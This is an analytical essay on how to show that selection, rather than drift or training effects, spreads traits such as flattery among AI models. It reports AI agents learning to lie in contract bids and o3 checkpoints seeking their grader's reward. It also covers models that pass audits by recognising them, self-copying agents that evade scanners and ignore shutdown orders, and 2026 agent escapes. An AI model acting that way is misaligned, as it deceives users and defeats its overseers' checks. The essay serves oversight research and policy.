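Mentions of goblins rose across several OpenAI models, but nothing in the company's account suggests that people chose those models because they mentioned goblins. A reward used in training explains the habit well enough. To show that selection spread a trait, an investigator needs evidence that people or programs copied systems with the trait more often, that their offspring inherited it, and that the trait, or something tied to it, caused the extra copying. At least five other processes can also make a trait more common.

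### Five rival explanations

Imagine that over two years flattering answers have become more common among the chatbots people use.

| Explanation | How it could raise flattery | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Some flattering lineages grow by luck | The same rise occurs in separate populations and exceeds the change in a neutral control |
| Biased mutation | Rewriting or retraining tends to add flattery, whichever systems people copy | Flattery stays level in a neutral control that makes variants in the same way |
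| Side effect of training | A reward for friendliness also makes each new version more flattering | Parents and offspring flatter equally, and only their shares have changed |
| Shared data source | Several developers train on the same flattering text | Lineages that never used the text show the same rise |
| Changed user base | New users more often ask for opinions on their own work | Flattery also rises on a fixed set of prompts |

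A neutral control is a comparison population whose members are copied and vary, but in which no trait gives an advantage. It addresses the first two explanations together because it shows how much a trait's frequency changes when nothing favours it.

A changed user base is the easiest explanation to exclude, because anyone with access to the old and new versions can run the same prompts on both. A shared data source is the hardest to exclude, because developers rarely reveal what they train on. Several explanations may also be true at once. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, came from training but may also have helped that version get released. Investigators therefore usually have to estimate how much each process contributed.

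### The market experiment and its neutral control

The arithmetic markets that Pilgrim and colleagues ran are the clearest demonstration so far that selection can spread an unwanted trait among AI agents. They ran each market ten times, with twenty agents per run. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when errors cost money, but fell to 10% when tokens cost money.

The design rules out three of the rival explanations, leaving drift and biased mutation. All agents ran the same fixed model and differed only in their prompts, so neither training nor new data could have changed them. Matching runs also used the same 25 questions, one per round.

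In the neutral control, where no money changed hands, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen members. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was significant at the usual 5% level before correction for the paper's twelve significance tests (*p* = 0.039), but not after (*p* = 0.117). The nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that the rewriting was unbiased. Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out that the rewriting itself raised accuracy. A model that has to vary a two-sentence prompt may tend to elaborate it, and a more elaborate prompt may encourage more step-by-step working.

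It is safer to compare the markets with the control than with their own starting points:

| Condition | Final accuracy | Final tokens per problem | Founding lineages left | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 94% | 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 10% | 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 67% | 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy in the accuracy market, which penalised errors, rose 57 points from the start but ended only 27 points above the control. Comparing with the control makes the token market's effect larger instead. Accuracy there fell 27 points from the start but ended 57 points below the control, so selection seems to have overcome a bias towards better answers. Both differences in accuracy from the control are statistically significant. The difference in tokens between the token market and the control is also significant, but the extra tokens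 in the accuracy market could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

The control matches the token market better than the accuracy market. It removed two agents per round, while bankruptcy removed an average of 1.99 in the token market and 0.74 in the accuracy market. Prompts in the accuracy market therefore went through fewer rewrites than the control's. If rewriting raises accuracy, the control overstates its effect in that market, and selection accounts for more than 27 points of the gain. A closer control would remove as many agents in each round as the corresponding market run did, but choose those agents and the parents at random.

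Agents in the same run resemble one another because they share ancestors, so the researchers counted each run as one observation. This gave them ten observations per condition instead of two hundred. If all ten runs move in the same direction, their before-and-after test gives a *p* of 0.002, the lowest it can reach. With five runs the lowest possible value would be 0.06, which is too high to be significant at the 5% level, and anyone studying the real AI market has only one run.

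### What the loss of lineages shows

All runs began with 20 founding prompts. In the control, chance alone reduced them to 6.7 lineages on average, so a fall in the number of lineages is not enough to show selection. The token market had the same turnover as the control but kept only 1.3, which chance would be very unlikely to produce in run after run. The accuracy market replaced prompts more slowly. Random replacement at that pace would have left about ten lineages, rather than the control's 6.7, and the market kept 5.1.

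When one founder's descendants take over, every quirk of its prompt can spread with them. Prompts late in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". A single run cannot show whether such a phrase saved tokens or merely belonged to a lineage that saved them in some other way. Repeated runs help because each has different founders. If instructions to skip the working save tokens, they should keep reappearing across runs, unlike accidental turns of phrase.

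### Traits that move together

Accuracy fell in the token market although payments did not depend on it. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 within the neutral control, so the link comes from how the model does arithmetic, not from selection. Biologists call traits linked in this way correlated traits.

A neutral population can also reveal these links in advance. In the control, accuracy rose by about 0.4 points for every extra token. At that rate, the 149-token reduction in the token market would lower accuracy by 59 points, more than enough to take it from 37% to zero. Accuracy actually fell to 10%, so the forecast was too pessimistic but correctly predicted a large drop. Before rewarding agents for shorter customer calls, for example, a company could generate a few hundred random variants of an agent, measure many traits in each, and see which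 traits correlate with short calls.

Soubki and colleagues call the indirect spread of a trait during training "hitchhiking". They demonstrate it in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Rewards depended only on a hidden quality score, not on a label the researchers gave to some answers. The label became more common when they had put it more often on good answers, and less common when they had put it more often on bad ones. They compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred from 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

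To find out whether a trait causes copying or only accompanies it, researchers have to change that trait and keep everything else the same. Soubki and colleagues describe how the biologist Malte Andersson did this with long-tailed widowbirds in 1982. Andersson trimmed some males' tail feathers and glued extra length onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, so the tail itself was attracting females.

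An equivalent experiment on a chatbot would randomly assign users to more or less flattering versions of the same model, then count how many stay. Companies that already run such trials could also vary flattery. A similar intervention, giving Pilgrim's agents a calculator, would probably have changed the result of the token market. The agents could have kept their answers short and still been right, so selection for short answers would have been unlikely to reduce accuracy.

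The market experiment shows that selection can cause a trait to spread, but not how often this happens elsewhere. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and adjusted the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. The agents never traded, talked or set prices. Wrong answers were not penalized in the token market, and they expect poor performers to do worse where customers check the work. The result is most relevant to work that is hard to check, such as long research reports, where a buyer notices the price at once and the errors much later.

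### Competition without unequal copying

Pilgrim and colleagues cite two other experiments in which competition made AI systems less honest. Neither involves selection among whole agents.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, then chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's favourite. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. An AI judge checked the models' output for falsehoods and other harmful content before and after training.

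Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training cut Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%, so training on audience approval does not increase disinformation in every model.

Some of the smaller changes could be noise. With the first method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is a rise from about 9 pitches to 15. The trained model also beat the original in only 50.08% of contests, so the extra misrepresentation, if real, led to almost no additional sales. El and Zou compared trained models with the same models before training. Adding a neutral control, a set of models trained on randomly chosen pitches, would show how much of the change came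 from the audience's choices.

The simulated customers chose among pitches, but their choices didn't affect how many copies were made of each model. Each model had one successor, however well its pitches sold. The whole change among models therefore counts as transmission in the Price equation.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent was told its true abilities, and an AI client picked a winner from the bidders' public statements. An AI auditor with access to the facts counted the lies. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Where the rules permitted deception, this process raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview from 12% to 56%, while lies made up a larger share of its statements.

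Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. To test that, they would have to fill a population with liars, add a few honest bidders, and copy the winners for many rounds. They instead limited each agent to a single rewrite to isolate the immediate effect of one session, so every agent had exactly one successor. Agents on the path they call "neutral" still learned from the results and tried to win, so that path is not a neutral control either.

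Lying also had little room to become more common, because before any rewriting, each of the six models told at least one lie in at least 84% of the single-round sessions, even when its instructions did not mention deception. Lying more did not reliably lead to more wins. In one pairing, the reported win rate was 80% when the instructions left deception out and 66% when they allowed it. If a platform copied the winners of such contests, selection might favour bidders that lied less often but more convincingly. Ying's results are good evidence that an agent can learn to deceive from competition, but they do not show which agents would multiply.

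### Selection inside a training run

Researchers can save checkpoints during training and intervene on them, which makes causes easier to establish there than in a market. The OpenAI o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied became much more sensitive to what they believed their grader rewarded. In a post on the same work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explain how they excluded a more innocent explanation. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style may adopt that style because it assumes users like it too. The researchers therefore taught one copy of the model that the grader wanted style *f* and another authority wanted the opposite, and taught a second copy the reverse:

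$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. This gap tended to grow during training. The gaps stayed small when the researchers set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation against one another, although a general increase in obedience would have affected those comparisons too. The method also detected a known case, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

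All the o3 checkpoints came from one training run. In December, vigji tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after similar training, but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce the trait, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

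Variety in the training tasks might explain such differences. *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and supports it with a toy model. Soubki's version of the Price equation helps to explain why. Training changes the probabilities of answers but not the mix of prompts, so the selection term splits exactly by type of task:

$$\Delta T=\sum_k \rho_k\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(\omega,s)$$

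Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *ρ*ₖ is the share of prompts that belong to task type *k*, *ω* is the factor by which an update changes an answer's probability, and *s* is the answer's trait score. Suppose there are ten equally common types of task. A trick that works only on spreadsheets might have a covariance of 0.05 there and zero elsewhere, so its average level would rise by 0.005 per update. Working out what the grader rewards might have a covariance of only 0.02, but on every type of task, so its average level would rise by 0.02. The broader strategy would spread four times as fast, even though it helps less on spreadsheets.

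In December, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to make such arguments quantitative. Van der Weij, Schindler and their co-authors predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

Chance also affects training. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own rewards. Half the runs used one wording of the request for a reward and half used another. All 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human feelings, one kind became a Party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. These runs had rewards, so they are not a neutral control, and self-chosen rewards probably magnify small chance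 differences. But a trait that appears in a company's single training run could still be an accident. Repeating the training on several smaller models would help show whether the procedure or luck produced the trait, since luck is a likely explanation if the trait appears in two of 60 runs but not if it appears in 58.

### Testing a time series against drift

Nobody can rerun the AI market ten times. Geneticists have the same difficulty with a single population sampled over many generations, and linguists have it with the history of a language. In 2014 Alison Feder, Sergey Kryazhimskiy and Joshua Plotkin published the frequency increment test for such data. Let *ν*ᵢ be the share of the population that has the trait at time *t*ᵢ. Drift moves the share up or down with equal probability, and it takes larger steps when the share is near 50%, so the test rescales each step:

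$$Y_i=\frac{\nu_i-\nu_{i-1}}{\sqrt{2\,\nu_{i-1}(1-\nu_{i-1})(t_i-t_{i-1})}}$$

If drift is the only force, the *L* rescaled steps should scatter around zero. The test compares their mean with their standard deviation *s*:

$$t=\frac{\bar Y}{s/\sqrt{L}}$$

Suppose a trait's share of chatbot use more than doubles over five generations, going from 20% to 32%, 30%, 44% and 45%. The four changes between generations, after rescaling, average 0.103 with a standard deviation of 0.130, which gives a *t* of 1.6 and a *p* of about 0.21. Drift could easily have caused this increase. If later changes had the same average and scatter, the result would become significant after about nine changes in total, or ten generations.

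A smoother climb to the same level, through 26%, 31% and 39%, gives a *t* of about 10 and a *p* of about 0.002, so a short series can pass the test if its trend is steady enough. But with only four steps, the result depends heavily on the assumption that drift produces normally distributed steps. A long advertising campaign would also produce an equally steady climb.

In 2017 Newberry and colleagues applied the test to changes in English grammar over the centuries. They rejected drift for some past-tense verbs, including the American shift from "dived" to "dove", but not for many others. Drift was stronger among rare words. Karjus and colleagues later found that the test's result can depend on how researchers group old texts into periods, such as decades or 20-year spans. An analyst of AI models would similarly have to choose whether to group data by month, quarter or release, and should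 choose before looking at the results.

### Are there enough generations?

The leading companies' models have probably not had enough major versions to show that selection caused a trait to spread. Outsiders could compare perhaps half a dozen versions of a developer's main line on one trait, so only a very steady trend would be convincing. Testing for selection also requires data on the shares of competing lineages over that time, not just scores for successive versions.

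Measuring shares every week would provide 52 steps a year. The extra steps help if people switch all the time, but a single price cut can move the share for weeks, and the steps in those weeks would not be independent. Drift also depends on the number of independent choices rather than the number of users. If a million people chose their chatbots independently, chance would typically move a 30% share by about 0.05 percentage points per generation. If 20 equally large companies chose for all their staff, chance would move it by about 10 points. So drift is not negligible even among a billion users when a few phone makers and employers decide what most of them use.

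A significant result can also mislead with AI, because models in a lineage inherit most of their traits together. If a lineage grows because it is cheap, its flattery, favourite words and coding style may all pass the test even though they didn't cause the growth. Merging models helps a little, because it puts traits into new combinations, as sex does in animals.

Open-weight models offer a better way to separate traits, because their family trees have many branches. An investigator could find places where a trait appeared independently and compare each new branch with its closest relative that lacks the trait. The two branches descend from the same parent, so they share much of what they inherited. Suppose the branch with the trait left more offspring in all six of six pairs. If the trait had no effect, the same kind of branch, with the trait or without it, would win all six about 3% of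 the time. With 100 pairs, winning 61 would be about as unlikely.

The pairs have to be independent. Cebrian found that three parent models account for about half the recorded fine-tuning links between image-capable models, so thousands of those descendants may have only a few separate origins. Well-known uploaders might also favour a trait and attract more users. Where a platform can randomly assign the trait, as Andersson did with the widowbirds' tails, it can avoid this confounding and get an answer within a single generation.

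## Collecting the indicators and setting thresholds

A platform that randomly varied how much its agents flatter people could soon find out whether flattery helps the agents spread, but it would have little reason to publish the answer. Most of the other indicators also depend on data held by a few kinds of company, each of which has reasons to keep it private.

### Who holds the data

| Holder | What it could supply | Why it might refuse |
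|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Research automation, rejected candidates, training targets | Competitors and courts could use the figures |
| Cloud companies | Running copies, and what survives a shutdown order | Customers expect privacy |
| Model repositories | Parent links and downloads | Stricter rules might drive uploaders away |
| Payment companies | Agents' purchases of computing power | Financial records are confidential |
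| Outside evaluators | The same tests on many developers' models | Access agreements may let developers redact results |

Measuring selection on one trait usually takes data from several of these holders. Suppose a repository records 10,000 downloads of a fine-tuned model, a cloud company runs 300 copies of it, and an evaluator finds that it flatters users in 45% of its answers. None of these figures alone gives a selection term. To combine them, the holders need a common label for the model, such as a hash, which is a short code computed from the model's weights. Exact copies have the same hash, but a fine-tune gets a new one, so investigators would still need the repository's parent links. Cloud companies rarely look inside customers' machines, so customers would have to declare the hashes.

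Confidentiality would make sharing easier. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems, possibly using industry-wide totals. But when few companies report, they can work out each other's figures from the totals. If two laboratories report and the government publishes an average of 40%, the laboratory that reported 30% knows that its rival reported 50%. Publishing broad ranges instead would make rivals' figures harder to work out.

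Protection in court may also give laboratories a reason to let auditors in. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new California law, SB 813, that creates government-approved auditors. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit will count as relevant evidence but won't settle the case. The law doesn't require laboratories to let auditors in.

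Cloud and payment companies would probably need a legal duty to report warning signs. Banks already have to report suspicious transactions, and a similar rule could cover accounts that keep buying computing power even though nobody has logged in for months. States could also share what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials might then notice that incidents in three states involved the same AI lineage.

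### Disclosure duties at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law lets them submit these summaries confidentially. From January 2027, a state office must also report every year on safety incidents, but the law requires only anonymised, aggregated information.

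New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it imposes no reporting duties in 2026. Registration for large developers is already open, and the attorney general has announced an enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The law's framework requirements are copied from California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so they should reach internal use too. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

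Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A slow rise in flattery, or in the number of agents without owners, would not normally qualify. Even a serious intrusion can fall outside the rules. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hacking by OpenAI's agents in July. One likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury (Goodwin, 2025, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*).

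The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering the indicators. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they meet duties under the AI Act that have applied since August 2025. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should consider whether a model could automate AI research or replicate itself. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the developer should tell the EU's AI Office within five days. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

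None of these rules appears to require a company to disclose how much of its research AI systems do, or which model descends from which. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California still has to respond to the prospect of fully automated AI research and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. On November 18 the state published recommendations that would address both, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations, which are not law, include transparency about automated research, a power to cap it, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

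AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which counts Illinois as a third state with a disclosure law, argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a reason to start with disclosure alone. But Moses points out that developers write most of the current disclosures themselves. A company can therefore comply fully without giving outsiders the means to check any of the indicators.

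### How counting can defeat itself

When people are penalized for a bad figure, they look for the easiest way to improve it. If regulators fined companies for agents without a named owner, a company could name one employee as the owner of 10,000 agents. The count of ownerless agents would fall to zero without anyone gaining control of them. A test of whether the named owner can stop a random sample of the agents would be harder to pass with paperwork alone.

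Selection can also corrupt a measure without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer audits 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 have a dangerous fault. Half of the faulty models recognise the audit and usually behave well in it. The audit catches 90% of the faulty models that don't recognise it and 10% of those that do, or 50 in all. Of the 50 faulty models that pass, 45 recognise audits. If these 50 become parents and their offspring inherit both properties, the same audit will catch only 18% of the next generation's faulty models. The developer will see fewer failures and may conclude that its models have improved.

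Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a broader version of this argument about agents that copy themselves. In a passage Boudry quotes, they compare imperfect containment to antibiotics. A drug that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and any control that misses some AI systems will similarly favour those best at evading it.

In a hypothetical population of a million self-copying agents, 1,000 are invisible to the defenders' scanner. Each month the defenders remove 90% of the visible agents, and then all the remaining agents double in number. After three months, the defenders have seen the visible population fall from 999,000 to about 8,000, but the invisible population has grown to 8,000. After ten months, there are more than a million invisible agents.

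In this example, the defenders were still right to act. Without them, there would have been eight million agents after three months, including the same 8,000 invisible ones. Removing visible agents makes the invisible ones more numerous only if it also frees resources they can use, such as the devices their rivals were using. Antibiotics can help resistant bacteria in this way by killing their competitors. The argument shows that a containment measure will lose effectiveness over time, but not that a weak measure is worse than none.

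Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate but doubts that this would be catastrophic. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, either. The one exception Boudry allows is an AI that improves itself so quickly that it wins before anyone can respond, which he finds implausible. He also concedes that humans hunted several large animal species to extinction, but expects feral AIs to face well-behaved AIs working for the defenders.

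The history of computer viruses suggests that persistence need not be disastrous, since Conficker lasted for years without bringing down the internet. It is weaker evidence about agents that could work out new ways to hide, because people wrote most of the improvements to viruses. Boudry's reply depends on defenders remaining fast enough, which investigators could measure. A new variant that doubles every five days grows fourfold if defenders take ten days to detect it, and 64-fold if they take 30.

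To notice evasion, investigators need a second detection method that nobody uses to decide which agents to remove. Agents gain nothing by evading this second method, although a trick that hides them from the main scanner may also hide them from it. If the main scanner once detected 90% of the agents that the second method found and now detects only 50%, the remaining agents are probably getting better at hiding. The drawback is that investigators would have to leave some unwanted agents running, though they should still remove any that are doing serious harm.

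### How certain should anyone be before acting?

Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, argue that people should not wait until the danger is obvious, because self-accelerating feedback makes its timing hard to predict. Boudry answers that false alarms also do harm. He cites Denmark, which suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. He also blames opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. But he notes that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a narrower version for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

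Part of this disagreement disappears if each response has its own threshold. Let *p* be the probability that selection has overtaken design, *C* the cost of responding if it hasn't, and *B* the net benefit of responding if it has. Responding is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+B}$$

An audit that costs 1 unit and would bring a net benefit of 49 is worthwhile if the probability of that benefit is above 2%. A pause in releases that costs 100 units and would bring a net benefit of 100 is worthwhile only if the probability is above 50%.

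Suppose the starting probability that selection has overtaken design is 1%, and a warning sign appears in 80% of cases where it has and 10% of cases where it hasn't. One sign raises the probability to about 7%, which justifies the audit but not the pause. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 39%, and a third to 84%. Real signs often have a common cause, such as a single change in how a company trains its models, so three of them will usually raise the probability less than this.

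Researchers in biosecurity face the same trade-off. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes that a biological AI model should get a closer review if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability, or if they will train it on sensitive data. These criteria are meant to catch every model with a substantial risk of misuse without delaying the many harmless ones. Similar triggers for selection might be agents that can launch copies of themselves, or a search that can alter its own evaluator.

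### Levels, trends and timing

An alarm also has to leave time to act. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, a response takes *r* months, and the situation becomes hard to reverse at level *L*, then the alarm has to go off at

$$L_{\text{alarm}}=L\times2^{-r/d}$$

Suppose agents without owners become unmanageable when they make up 16% of all agents, and their share doubles every three months. If a response takes a year, the alarm threshold has to be 1%. That delay is realistic for legislation, since Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January. If officials also rely on a yearly report that is a year out of date, the threshold falls to about 0.06%. At that level, mistakes about who owns an agent would far outnumber the real cases. Preparing a faster response, such as an agreement that lets cloud companies suspend accounts within days, would do more good than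 trying to measure so small a share.

Nobody knows the right value of *L*, so trends are often more useful than levels. Trends still need a minimum count, because a rise from two ownerless agents to four may be chance, while a rise from 2,000 to 4,000 is unlikely to be. A trend alarm can also miss a population that is already dangerous but has stopped growing, so investigators need a level alarm as well.

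The growing share of research done by AI is an early sign, but it can appear while people still have full control, so it will produce many false alarms. False alarms are much less likely when there is evidence that unintended copying advantages have outweighed intended changes for several generations, but by then the trait involved may be in thousands of downloaded copies. It seems sensible to let early signs trigger simple checks and to reserve more burdensome measures for late ones, except when a trait would be very hard to reverse, because conclusive evidence may then come too late.

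### Two invented populations

No single sign is enough, as two made-up populations illustrate. The trait is how often agents carry on working after an order to stop.

| Indicator | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that AI completes unaided | 90% | 10% |
| Agents without an accountable owner | 0% | 12% |
| Active lineages that nobody can stop | 0 | 140 |
| Intended change in the trait per generation | −3 points | 0 points |
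| Change from unintended copying advantages | +0.5 points | +2 points |

In population A, a few companies let AI systems do almost all their research. People write down a target for the trait before each training run and reject any candidate that misses it. In population B, hobbyists write most of the agents by hand and share them as templates. Many agents keep running after their owners lose interest, and those that ignore orders to stop survive longer and launch more copies.

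Selection has overtaken design for this trait in B, while in A deliberate change is still six times as large as the unintended effect. Someone who tracked only research automation would worry about A instead of B. So would someone who averaged the first two rows into an index, because A would score 45% and B 11%.

The count of ownerless agents would flag B whether or not B's agents launched copies. Population A also deserves attention, because if its agents handle a thousand times as many conversations as B's, a small mistake there could do more harm. Publishing the indicators side by side would show these differences, which an index would hide.

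### Tracking human influence

People can also lose influence over the institutions that decide which AI systems get copied. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they need human workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI systems replace people in those roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them, even if each AI system follows its instructions. Losses in one area can then spread to others. For example, a company that earns more by replacing staff can spend some of the money lobbying for rules that let it replace more.

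Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure human influence directly. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. The complexity of new laws could show whether people can still understand them. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell helpful assistance from a real loss of influence, and where the tipping points are.

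These figures would help explain selection among AI systems, but they would not measure it. When human customers do most of the buying, their preferences largely determine which agents get copied. If AI systems did 60% of the buying, an agent could spread by appealing mainly to other AI systems.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Their scenario leaves out much of the resistance that new technologies provoke, such as political movements and open conflict. People respond to what they expect from a technology as well as to its actual effects, just as a rumour about a bank can cause a run on it. A forecast of gradual decline could therefore prompt action that prevents it.

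Events in 2026 partly support Jedlička. After agents broke out of test environments, California's governor ordered a review of the state's AI laws, and the November proposals followed within two months. But those incidents were conspicuous, and Kulveit and colleagues' case is stronger for slow changes that no one notices. They also warn that economic pressure can weaken a response after it has begun. Publishing the indicators could provide some of the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing.

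### What each alarm should trigger

An alarm achieves little if officials have to invent a response after it goes off. *From capability uplift to capability governance* describes an "if–then" strategy from biosecurity, which links an observable development to an evaluation and then to a proportionate response. The same format could work for the signs of selection:

| If this appears | First check | If the check confirms it |
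|---|---|---|
| Agents do more research, and people review less of it | Plant faulty candidates among the real ones | Hold releases until reviewers catch an agreed share |
| A search can alter its own evaluator | Rescore the winners with a clean copy | Discard the affected results and repeat the search |
| Agents keep computing after a shutdown order | Repeat the order and trace the payments | Cut off the accounts and warn other cloud companies that day |
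| The share of ownerless agents doubles twice | Test a sample for mistakes about ownership | Have hosts pause agents that nobody claims within 30 days |
| An unpredicted trait rises in several developers' models | Look for shared training data | Correct the data, or test for selection if there is none |
| Unintended copying advantages outweigh intended changes for three generations | Vary the trait at random among users | Change the ranking or other rule that favours it |

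Some events should trigger a response even when no trend is visible. Rana and Singh propose fixed limits for releasing agents, including bans on agents acquiring cloud resources on their own or deploying themselves unsupervised. One confirmed breach would be enough to withdraw an agent, provided its developer can still reach every copy. They therefore want developers to be able to revoke each variant and to pass shutdown tests specified in advance. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memory, merged models and reward models. Hobbyists' agents would mostly escape that requirement, so repositories would have to collect at least the parent links.

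Costly responses are the hardest to enforce because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the incentive to get around a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices. A company that loses millions of dollars for each week of a pause has good reason to argue that the alarm was false, or to stop collecting the data that set it off. Regulators can discourage companies from withholding data by treating missing data as a failed check. They can limit losses from false alarms by having a hold on releases lapse after 30 days unless an independent evaluator has confirmed the problem.
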